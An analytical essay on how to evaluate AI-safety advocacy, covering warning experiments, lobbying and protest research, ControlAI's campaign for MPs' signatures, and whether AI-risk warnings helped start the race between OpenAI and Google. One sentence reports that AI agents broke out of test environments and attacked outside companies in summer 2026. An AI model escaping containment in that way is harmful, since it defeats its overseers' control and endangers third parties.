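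Even if the fall was real, nobody knows what would have happened without the warnings, and concern might have dropped even further. Millions of people began to use chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and many may have stopped fearing them after using them for tasks such as writing emails. The fall might also have caused the warnings, if campaigners warned more loudly because they saw concern slipping.

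The warnings may not have reached enough people to cause such a fall. If one person in five had noticed them, and every worried person in that group had stopped worrying as a result, concern would have dropped by about 13 points, from 67% to 54%. To cause the full reported drop of 31 points, the warnings would have had to reach nearly half the public and end the concern of every worried person they reached. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, which suggests that few people were paying attention.

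A before-and-after comparison is more convincing when little else can happen in between. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University, where Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction, followed by 35 minutes of discussion. The audience estimated the probability of this before and after the event. A change in their estimates within the hour would almost certainly be due to the event, though people who choose to attend such a talk may react differently from other people. The same reasoning does not work over two years, because too much else changes.

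Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence on the question, and they suggest the opposite, since the warnings they tested raised concern about catastrophe. The experiments don't rule out a backlash that builds slowly, because people who become more worried after one warning may still stop listening after they have heard fifty and seen no disaster.

### Whether the effects last, and what people then want

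None of the experimental results above comes from re-interviewing people months later. Trippenbach and colleagues finished their fieldwork in two days. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a similarly quick design, in which participants give their views before and after reading a packet of articles (in one version, about severe risks to society). A campaign that hopes to influence a vote next year needs to know how much of the effect will remain by then.

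Measuring how much of a warning's effect lasts takes many more people, because a faded effect is harder to detect. Suppose 40% of people would support a strict AI law without seeing a warning, and the warning immediately raises support by 5 percentage points. The following sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the remaining effect at the 5% significance level if half the participants ignore the invitation to the later survey.

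| Effect remaining | People needed in each group | People to recruit in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,530 | 3,060 |
| 2.5 points | 6,080 | 12,150 |
| 1 point | 37,780 | 75,560 |

A small lasting effect would still matter, because a one-point shift among all voters can decide a close election. Social Change Lab budgeted at most about $8 per participant. At that price, recruiting two groups of 75,560 to detect such an effect would cost about $1.2 million, plus the later survey. That is little compared with what Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026.

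Researchers could also track behaviour instead of opinions. Court and hospital records allowed McCord to study even the men who never answered her letters. US records of political donations and of who voted (though not how) could serve a similar purpose for people who had agreed to take part. Campaigners would learn a good deal from an experiment that found higher concern on the first day but no increase in donations or voting after a year.

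A longer follow-up would not show whether the effect was positive or negative unless researchers also asked about the AGI race. The Harvard survey used a well-known statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who agrees with it, or who signs a petition for AI regulation, may still want their own government to build superintelligence before China does.

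Rivalry with China was not among Trippenbach and colleagues' six themes. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to read an extinction warning, an article that presents AI as a race with China, both or neither. Researchers would then ask them whether their country should slow down, seek a treaty or try to win, and ask again a year later. If the warning alone increased support for a treaty, but increased support for racing when people also read the article about China, campaigners would learn that the same message can help or harm depending on what else is in the news.

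That experiment would still measure only what the public wants. Whether a country joins an AGI race depends on ministers, officials and company executives, and there are too few of them to assign to groups at random. To find out how public pressure changes what they do, researchers mostly have to study campaigns and protests whose timing and location they did not choose.

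## Observational studies of lobbying, protest and policy change

In 2010 the US Congress passed a major health care law and dropped a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions, although campaigners had prepared for both on a similar scale. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former research director at a large foundation, discussed this contrast and argued that evaluating advocacy takes trained judgement and that the methods used to evaluate a job-training class are almost useless for it.

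The health campaign had decades of work behind it, including a failure in the early 1990s. Advocates had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, media and coalitions. They had also been in talks for years with small businesses, which could have blocked reform. The climate campaign wanted cap and trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. Its supporters included a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a wide range of environmental groups united behind one policy, and large companies, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcomes might be "mainly a function of dumb luck".

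Two cases aren't enough to establish that. The climate bill may have faced stronger opponents or placed greater demands on voters. But a funder who graded the two campaigns on preparation in 2009 would have given them similar marks, while one who graded them on results in 2011 would have called one strategy brilliant and the other a failure.

Teles and Schmitt gave several reasons why the effects of advocacy are hard to judge. A cause can stall for decades and then advance suddenly, so a lack of progress is weak evidence of failure. Tactics also become less effective as opponents adapt. Phoning Congress in large numbers was persuasive until every group did it, and public-interest lawsuits worked less well once their targets had built legal organisations of their own. Many groups contribute to any success, some of them without meaning to. For example, academic research on hospital costs and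 political organising unrelated to health both helped the health law.

Early wins can also backfire. A modest law may convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, exhaust the campaign's supporters and alert its opponents. This is a problem for AI safety organisations because most of the successes they can report are early wins.

### Portfolios, organisations and excuses

Teles and Schmitt advised funders to spread their money over many strategies and judge the total return over the longest practical period, because a reform has to last after it passes. Airline deregulation lasted, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was gradually undone. They also suggested evaluating organisations instead of individual campaigns, by asking whether a group adapts well, attracts good people and is listened to by policymakers. They compared the ideal evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who combines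 many sources without fully trusting any of them.

In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles said the article was meant as a shield people could use "to push back against nonsense" such as counts of retweets. A weak organisation can use the same defence. If success is often due to luck and results take decades, its staff can explain away any failure, and the funder who chose them has reasons to accept these explanations.

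A short run of failures is weak evidence that a funder chose its grants badly. Suppose, for illustration, that each grant has a 5% chance of a major win in a well-chosen portfolio and a 2% chance in a badly chosen one. Twenty grants without a win would happen 36% of the time with the good portfolio and 67% of the time with the bad one. A board that initially considered the two equally likely should then be only 65% confident that it had chosen badly. After 100 grants without a win, it should be 96% confident. These figures assume that grants succeed or fail independently, but one change of government can cause dozens of campaigns to fail at once.

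Diversification also works better in investing than in advocacy, because an investor can lose only the money invested, while a campaign that provokes an AGI race can do damage far beyond its budget. If one of ten grants lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and another raises it by two without anyone noticing, the funder sees one success and nine grants that seem to have achieved nothing, even though the portfolio has raised the risk by one point overall.

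Teles and Schmitt warned that people competing for funding judge their rivals too harshly and their friends too generously, which is a serious problem in a field as small as AI safety. Their best evidence for trusting funders' judgement is that conservative foundations did well by reading their grantees' work instead of demanding metrics, but they don't compare these foundations with ones that did demand metrics.

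Tsui, Hearn and Young (2014) agreed in *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy* that one group can rarely claim sole credit for a policy, but wrote that complexity "is not an excuse" for failing to ask what caused a change.

### How often lobbying changes policy

Larger samples can at least show what usually happens. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues drew a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington, weighted toward the busier issues. They interviewed more than 300 people, identified who was on each side and followed the issues for four years. Policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues after four years, but where it had, the change was usually substantial.

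The side that spent more on lobbying got its way about half the time, so spending was a poor predictor of who won. Having more senior government officials as allies was a far better predictor.

Money may still have an effect. Existing policy reflects earlier victories by wealthy interests, which then only need to prevent change. A group may also spend most when it expects to lose, which would hide any benefit from the spending. Rich and poor organisations were also often on the same side, so the sides differed less in wealth than individual organisations did.

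The study is still a useful check on optimism. Four in ten issues that already attracted Washington lobbyists saw a change within four years, and advocates for a new and unfamiliar law should probably expect worse odds. The finding on money is mildly encouraging for ControlAI, but the finding on official allies is not, because ControlAI has had far less contact with ministers than industry has.

Four years may also be too short. Paul Sabatier, who studied how coalitions of advocates compete over policy, argued in 1988 that researchers should follow a policy for a decade or more, long enough for officials to write it, carry it out and revise it at least once. He noted that some ambitious programmes looked like failures after a few years but much better later, while some early successes faded.

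Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017), in *Refining advocacy assessment*, drew on advocacy programmes they had worked with in countries at all income levels. They saw substantial but incomplete progress over periods of 4 to 10 years, and other people had often laid the foundations before the programme began. A longer study covers more of a campaign's results, but also more causes unrelated to the campaign.

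### Rain, rallies and votes

The effects of protests are hard to measure because protests tend to be largest where people already agree with the protesters. Andreas Madestam and three colleagues (2013) used rainfall to get around this problem. They studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due. Rain kept people at home in some counties, and the researchers compared those counties with dry ones that had been equally likely to get rain.

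The dry counties later had a stronger movement and more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. The researchers estimated that each additional protester added roughly 7 to 14 Republican votes. Members of Congress with larger rallies in their districts also voted more conservatively.

The method divides the difference in votes by the difference in attendance. If rain keeps 100 people away from a rally and the party later gets 1,000 fewer votes in that county, the estimate is 10 votes per protester. This is right only if the rain affected later votes by shrinking the rally and in no other way. If 500 of those votes were lost because of some other effect of the rain, the true figure is 5.

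Jonathan Mellon challenged that assumption in a review of studies that use weather in this way. He found 194 other variables that researchers had linked to the weather, any of which could provide a second route from rain to the outcome. Most of them seem unlikely to connect rain on one Wednesday to lost votes 19 months later, and the wet and dry counties had voted similarly beforehand. Alicia Cooperman (2017) raised a separate problem. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so thousands of counties amount to far fewer independent comparisons, and the usual margins of error can be too narrow. She demonstrated this with a study of rain and voter turnout, not with the Tea Party data.

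Spillovers are a problem here too. If television coverage of the rallies energised Democrats equally in rainy and dry counties, comparing those counties would not show that effect.

Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that violent and nonviolent protests for the same cause could push voters in opposite directions. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. Using rainfall as an instrument for violent protest after Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, he estimated that the violence moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided that year's presidential election.

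Wasow's two results depend on different assumptions. The first requires that counties near nonviolent protests would otherwise have voted like similar counties further away, but activists chose where to march and may have picked places that were already changing. The second requires that rain in April affected votes in November only through violent protest. Rain would also have kept peaceful mourners at home, so the estimate may combine the effects of violent and peaceful protest. Mellon's objection applies here too.

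Other evidence suggests that violence does not always have this effect. Ryan Enos and two colleagues (2019) compared voting in Los Angeles before and after the 1992 riot and found that local voters became more willing to pay for public schools.

These studies make it hard to assume that a protest helps its cause, but they don't show which kind of protest about AI would backfire. They were also published too late to guide the people involved. The Tea Party study appeared four years after the rallies, and Wasow's result on the 1968 election appeared 52 years after the vote.

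### Did ControlAI persuade a hundred parliamentarians?

Evaluators can't count on a natural experiment, such as rain that reduces turnout at some protests, so they often have to examine a single case in detail. Tsui and colleagues recommend two methods for this. In process tracing, evaluators look for evidence that each step of a proposed explanation took place, and test it against rival explanations. In contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, they assess whether a group was one of several causes that together produced a result. They write down the expected chain of events, gather evidence for each link, look for other influences, and then collect more evidence where the account is weakest.

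ControlAI campaigns in the British Parliament, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote that the organisation had "proven" that engaging democratic institutions directly on extinction risk works. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the campaign's work with parliamentarians, describes the campaign in more detail in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff.

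By her account, the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Numbers then rose steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and growth sped up. When the campaign first showed its statement to parliamentary staff and MPs, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than a hundred parliamentarians went on to sign it.

That failed prediction is good evidence that the signatures weren't inevitable. García Martínez's own lesson, that she should demand much more evidence before changing a message she cares about deeply, is more doubtful. The rule served her well here, but it would also make campaigners slower to drop a harmful message.

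Process tracing sorts evidence by how much it can prove, using four tests:

- A "straw in the wind" slightly favours an explanation. The faster growth after 50 supporters is one, since introductions from colleagues, better briefings or alarming news about AI could each have caused it.
- A "hoop test" is one that an explanation must pass to survive. If a briefing persuaded a lawmaker, it must have come before the signature.
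- A "smoking gun" strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence proves little. An email in which a lawmaker refuses to sign, followed by a briefing and a signature, would be one.
- A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Such evidence is rare, and nobody is likely to have a recording of an MP changing their mind.

The hoop test already shows that ControlAI can't have persuaded all 125 signatories in briefings, though it may well have prompted every signature by asking for it. lgonza counted a little over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a different politician who hadn't yet signed, the 48.5% success rate would account for only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come in some other way, for instance by email or at the start of a meeting. lgonza attributes 5 to 10 to emails from constituents.

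Smoking-gun evidence, such as a written refusal from before the briefing, would help with the other 78. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the briefing persuaded a particular MP and that the MP already agreed. If a written refusal turns up in 30% of cases of persuasion and 2% of cases of prior agreement, finding one would raise the evaluator's confidence in persuasion from 50% to 94%, while failing to find one would lower it only to 42%.

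### Rival explanations for the signatures

Some signatories probably agreed before they met ControlAI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025), García Martínez said she had first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI. But she also reported that 80–85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, so prior agreement is unlikely to explain most of the signatures.

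At that point one in three had signed. For the overall rate to reach 48.5% a year later, about 60% of the later meetings must have led to a signature, unless some earlier contacts signed after a delay. Practice may have improved the briefings, but the news had also changed. García Martínez names two outside influences, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

The wording of the statement may also have made signing easy for Labour politicians. Signatories ask Britain to deliver on its "promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". That promise comes from Labour's manifesto, as a supporter of a ban on superintelligence noted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). A Labour MP could sign simply to hold the government to party policy. This can't explain the Conservative signatories,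 and García Martínez noticed little difference between the parties in her meetings.

Other people were making the same case. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, and several British parliamentarians signed it, according to The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Peers could also read a House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control.

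Lord Hunt set out his reasons publicly in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He mentioned ControlAI as one of the groups demanding a ban, then cited the head of MI5, the AI Security Institute, the International AI Safety Report and the heads of two AI companies. These citations don't establish that the sources mattered more than the campaign. García Martínez recommends using the International AI Safety Report to explain loss of control to lawmakers, so someone who cites it may have heard of it from ControlAI. An evaluator therefore needs to know when and where each signatory first came across the report.

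| Rival explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The signatories already agreed | Speeches or articles on AI risk from before ControlAI's first email | A written refusal before the briefing |
| News about AI persuaded them | Sign-ups cluster after big stories, and lawmakers nobody briefed raise extinction too | Sign-ups follow briefings within days, even in quiet weeks |
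| Labour MPs were backing party policy | Labour MPs sign more readily than others and go no further than regulation | Similar rates in all parties, and Labour signatories who also back a ban |
| Another group or an official body persuaded them | They had its reports before ControlAI contacted them | They repeat arguments found only in ControlAI's briefing |
| Signing was a cheap courtesy | They do nothing further | They risk something, for example by voting against their party |

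ControlAI's emails, calendar and meeting notes, together with the public record of debates, could settle much of this. Interviews would help less. Buffardi and colleagues observe that advocacy consists largely of private conversations and that both sides may exaggerate or play down their influence, so an evaluator can't assume that the errors run in one direction.

Other countries don't provide a clean comparison either. ControlAI says it uses its British supporters to win over lawmakers in Canada, Germany and the United States, so the British campaign affects those countries too.

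A small experiment would be better. García Martínez recommends relentless follow-up emails, and the campaign could randomly choose which lawmakers get one this month and which get one next month. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second signed this month, about 280 lawmakers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would measure the effect of a follow-up email, though colleagues in different groups talking to each other would make that effect harder to measure.

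### From signatures to government policy

ControlAI's contribution to later outcomes is harder to trace. Miotti's report says that the coalition's work "led to" two debates in the House of Lords, and ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says that it "sparked" them. An evaluator could check these claims by finding out who requested each debate, whether ControlAI had briefed them, and whether they had already planned to raise the subject.

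The evidence that the campaign had an effect is much better for a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), so without the campaign this bill would not exist. But it followed a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies. Even Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, credited the resignation of an Anthropic engineer that month with getting lawmakers' attention. Without ControlAI, Sobel or somebody else might have introduced a different bill.

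Introducing a bill also does not mean it will pass. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law and that this one had no government backing. It also reports that the government had rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch", which was the purpose of the data-centre amendment that ControlAI had advised on. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that when the campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, the responsible department replied that AI was already regulated.

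The government's tone later changed. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, told a committee of lawmakers that AI was at a "tipping point" and that controlling it would be Britain's main goal when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited the AI Security Institute. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and given it a draft bill, so it may have contributed to the change. But the change of prime minister, the institute's advice and the summer's incidents are all strong alternative explanations. Dated advice to ministers, or government documents that borrow from ControlAI's draft, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

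Campaigns can go very differently after lawmakers sign up. According to lgonza, 412 MPs signed on to Friends of the Earth's climate campaign, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

Even if an evaluator could show exactly how ControlAI's briefings led to policy, the worry that its message could encourage an AGI race would remain. Berger, an interviewee quoted in Fortune (2026), counted both formal recognition of superintelligent AI and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" as part of success. To find out how many signatories share that view, an evaluator would have to track their votes on both AI spending and AI safety.

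## The historical case that AI-risk warnings helped start the AGI race

Some people in AI safety suspect that warnings about AI helped start an AGI race. In their account, early advocates helped the founders of DeepMind find an investor, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alarmed Elon Musk, who then helped found OpenAI as a safer rival to Google. The success of OpenAI's large language models then drew other companies into the race.

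Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said much the same in a post on 3 February 2023 (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The post was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky was by then one of Altman's harshest critics, but it is still a founder's account of why OpenAI exists.

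Some parts of the story rest on records from the time, some on what participants or biographers said later, and some only on inference.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky helped DeepMind to win an early investor | Claimed |
| Musk read *Superintelligence* and warned the public about AI | Documented |
| The book caused Musk's alarm | Inferred |
| Musk and Altman founded OpenAI so that Google would not get AGI first | Documented, as the reason they gave each other |
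| OpenAI brought large language models forward | Inferred |
| ChatGPT set off an open commercial race | Documented order of events, inferred cause |

### DeepMind's early investors

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The technology investor Peter Thiel was one of its first backers. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping to connect the company to Thiel. These accounts agree with Altman's, but they may all derive from the same story.

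Even if the story is true, it isn't clear that warnings helped start the race. Hagey notes that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake people, and became pessimistic later. Thiel also had his own reasons for investing. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in it. By late 2012 he thought it was too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. Other investors could probably have replaced him by then, but that would have been harder in 2010.

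Money from people worried about AI risk played a smaller part than some accounts suggest. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, corrected the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He wrote that his fund had missed DeepMind's first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

### How fear of Google led to OpenAI

In August 2014 Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk claimed in court to have explained his fears to President Obama in 2015.

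The best evidence on how OpenAI began comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission as a non-profit. *OpenAI email archives* collects the founders' messages from the court record and from OpenAI's own posts.

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. A month later he said the goal was to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

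Altman's emails help explain how a warning can lead to a race. Someone who believes AGI is dangerous might try to prevent it, but if they also believe nobody can, they have a reason to build it before a less careful rival does. The founders held both beliefs, and they started a laboratory as much because of the second as the first.

OpenAI and DeepMind began competing for staff at once. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI publicly launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. OpenAI raised its founding staff's salaries by $100,000 the next day. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

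Musk gave a more personal explanation in his testimony, claiming that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a founder of Google, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk dated the quarrel to 2015, but his biographer Walter Isaacson put it in 2013, a year before Bostrom's book came out. If Isaacson is right, the book may have reinforced Musk's alarm but can't have started it. Earlier writing on AI risk could still have influenced him, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been producing it for years.

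The trial did not settle any of this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the jury took less than two hours in May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late, and he said he would appeal. The judge had made clear that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. Both sides also had reasons to slant the history. Musk wanted to look like a betrayed benefactor, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted to portray him as the loser of a power struggle who now owned a competitor. The emails are more trustworthy than the testimony because the founders wrote them before they fell out.

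### What evaluators could have concluded in 2016, 2020 and 2023

Most evaluators in 2016 would have called the AI-risk warnings a success. A prominent book had reached some of the most powerful people in technology, and Musk and others had announced a billion-dollar commitment to OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that promised to benefit humanity. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute published a book that still counted OpenAI's creation as progress.

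OpenAI's early critics mostly worried about its plan to share its technology, rather than about a race. The blog *Slate Star Codex* questioned the plan six days after OpenAI's launch. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record sent the essay to Musk and said that OpenAI's approach "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that OpenAI could become less open as AGI drew nearer, and that sharing everything for now would help with recruitment. OpenAI did later become more secretive, so an evaluator who tracked the critics' worry about openness might have concluded that OpenAI had dealt with it, even though the competition with Google continued.

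By 2020 the signs were mixed. OpenAI had created a "capped-profit" company in 2019 to raise billions of dollars, but a non-profit board still controlled it. Its staff of around 100 included a safety team and a policy team. It had promised to merge with a like-minded organisation if that would avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise. In mid-2020 it released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors.

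Insiders had doubted that OpenAI would matter. Musk left the board in February 2018, and that December he wrote that without a dramatic change, the chance of OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." If he had been right, OpenAI's founding would have had almost no effect on the race. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, had moved to Musk's car company Tesla. In January 2018 he suggested that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google, but still publishing its research, might be "making things worse" by giving Google ideas.

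In 2023 an evaluator could see that a race was under way. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and Google, Microsoft and many start-ups were rushing to release rivals. But advocates could also count that year's Future of Life Institute open letter and Bletchley Park summit in their favour. The emails between OpenAI's founders were still private. OpenAI and the courts began releasing them in 2024, about nine years after Altman's first message to Musk.

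ChatGPT came out more than eight years after Bostrom's book, and the early proxies looked favorable for most of that time. If the warnings did raise the risk, this is how a surrogate paradox could look to the people involved. Whether the warnings raised the risk depends on what would have happened without them.

### Would Musk have acted without the warnings?

The case that he would not have done so starts with his reading. He recommended Bostrom's book and, according to a comment under the email archive, he and Altman both met Bostrom in 2015. His worry that DeepMind might gain control of the world resembles the book's argument that whoever first builds a superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

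But Musk had other sources of alarm. He said in court that he wanted to avoid a "Terminator" outcome, referring to the 1984 film, and he personally distrusted Page and Hassabis. Another commenter on the emails thought Musk would have found some reason to start an AI company anyway, because ambitious people like him tend to believe they can do the most important thing better than anyone else. That is a guess about his character, but his history of founding companies, including a for-profit AI company after he left OpenAI, gives it some support.

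The warnings probably led Musk to get involved sooner and shaped what he asked for, such as a non-profit that would share its benefits. It is harder to believe that he would have ignored AI altogether without them.

### Would OpenAI have formed without Musk?

Altman proposed the project first, and he had Y Combinator's money, building and contacts. He suggested a governing group of himself, Musk and three other rich people: Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. After Musk left, OpenAI found new investors and grew much larger.

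The early months depended more heavily on Musk. Greg Brockman, another founder, had discussed a figure of $100 million, but Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". He eventually gave at least $38 million, less than 4% of the announced sum, but the promise made it easier to hire people Google was trying to keep.

Sutskever is the clearest case. On the morning of the launch, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes Musk as testifying that he recruited Sutskever, that Page never spoke to him again because of it, and that only he could get Microsoft's chief executive on the phone. The emails confirm that Musk offered to call wavering recruits himself, but they don't show whether anyone else could have persuaded Sutskever.

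Altman would probably have started an AI lab even without Musk, but it might have been smaller, started later or been less able to hire from Google. Any of those differences could have kept it from mattering.

### Would large language models have come later without OpenAI?

Mallaby's reviewer says DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and temporarily fell behind as a result. Scaling laws predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Hassabis and his colleagues had dismissed OpenAI's work as engineering and brute force. This suggests that DeepMind, the leading laboratory at the time, would not have built a model like GPT-3 as early as OpenAI did.

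Other Google researchers, however, invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. That July, Sutskever estimated that the Google Brain team had about 100,000 graphics chips, far more than OpenAI had. He had worked at Google before OpenAI and already believed that computing power set the pace of discovery. If Musk had never recruited him, Sutskever might have tested that belief at Google with more chips, so estimating OpenAI's effect on the race also requires considering what its researchers would have done elsewhere.

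By October 2022, OpenAI expected competition. Altman told its board in an email on 1 October that he wanted to release a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does" (quoted from the trial record in Willison 2026). DeepMind, Google and Meta had already matched or passed GPT-3 with large models of their own. But they may have built them only because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so we can infer little from their progress about what would have happened without GPT-3.

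Estimates of the delay vary. The quiet-timeline essay, an imagined history of AI without Yudkowsky's influence, has language models reaching the computing scale of GPT-3.5 in 2025, about three years later than they actually did. One critic guessed that progress would be only six months to a year behind by that date. Others point out that solar power made little headway for years after investors lost interest. But language models had better commercial prospects than early solar panels, since Google was already using related systems for translation. A delay of one to three years therefore seems more plausible than decades, although nobody has a good method for estimating it.

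### Multiplying the links

An invented example shows how to combine these judgements. Suppose an evaluator assigns the following probabilities:

- A: without the warnings, Musk would not have backed an AI laboratory (0.7).
- B: without Musk, OpenAI would not have formed (0.6).
- C: without OpenAI, the race would have started at least two years later (0.5).

If all three hold, the warnings brought the race forward by at least two years. The evaluator multiplies and gets

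0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21.

Each of the three links in the chain looks fairly strong, but the chance that all three hold is only about one in five.

The multiplication is correct only if 0.6 is the probability of B given A, and 0.5 is the probability of C given both A and B. In symbols,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If the evaluator instead considered each link separately, the chain's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 given the three numbers. It can't exceed 0.5, because the chain requires C. It could be 0 if one link holds mostly in cases where another fails.

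In this history the links probably hold or fail together, because they all depend on how many able and wealthy people were ready to build AGI around 2015. Two cases can illustrate this, each equally likely. If there were many such people, Musk, OpenAI and the early language models were all easy to replace, and the links have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If there were few, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The averages are still 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, but the whole chain has a probability of 0.03 in the first case and about 0.65 in the second, which averages to 0.34. Treating the links as independent gives 0.21, which is more than a third lower.

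For the second question, the evaluator should ask whether OpenAI would have formed with neither Musk nor the warnings, because the counterfactual world lacks both. Without the warnings, Altman might never have wondered whether anyone could stop AI, and Sutskever might have cared less about who controlled it. This makes OpenAI's formation less likely than if only Musk were absent, which raises the figure for B.

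This calculation omits other effects the warnings may have had, for example through Altman alone or through DeepMind's founding, which would raise the total. The inputs are also so uncertain that the result barely narrows the range of plausible estimates. Lowering all three numbers by 0.2 gives 0.06, and raising them by 0.2 gives 0.50. An evaluator could reach either figure in good faith from the same emails.

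### Was an earlier race a worse one?

If the race had started later, safety researchers, regulators and the public would have had longer to prepare, and AI companies would have felt less pressure to release products quickly. One commenter on the founders' emails thinks their story proves that people should refuse to speed up AI at all, however clever their reasons. The emails do show the founders being drawn into competition, but that conclusion depends on the race they helped start being worse than the one that would have replaced it.

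The quiet-timeline essay makes the opposing case by imagining a history without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, in which nobody in the industry takes AGI seriously. Cloud companies sell language models as dull office infrastructure. They mostly skip training on people's preferences, because it is expensive and customers can add a blacklist. When automated agents cause harm, companies buy monitoring dashboards, and nobody calls for a pause. When somebody notices that larger models work much better, chips are already plentiful, so companies scale up quickly. By 2028, AI has nearly caught up with a real-world forecast of fast progress. People start to worry about safety after most of the important decisions have been made.

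If that is right, early advocates made AI come sooner, but they also brought people who worried about catastrophe into the industry and spread its growth over more years, which gave others time to react. Some people in AI safety similarly think it lucky that DeepMind and OpenAI led the field rather than a trading firm or an advertising business.

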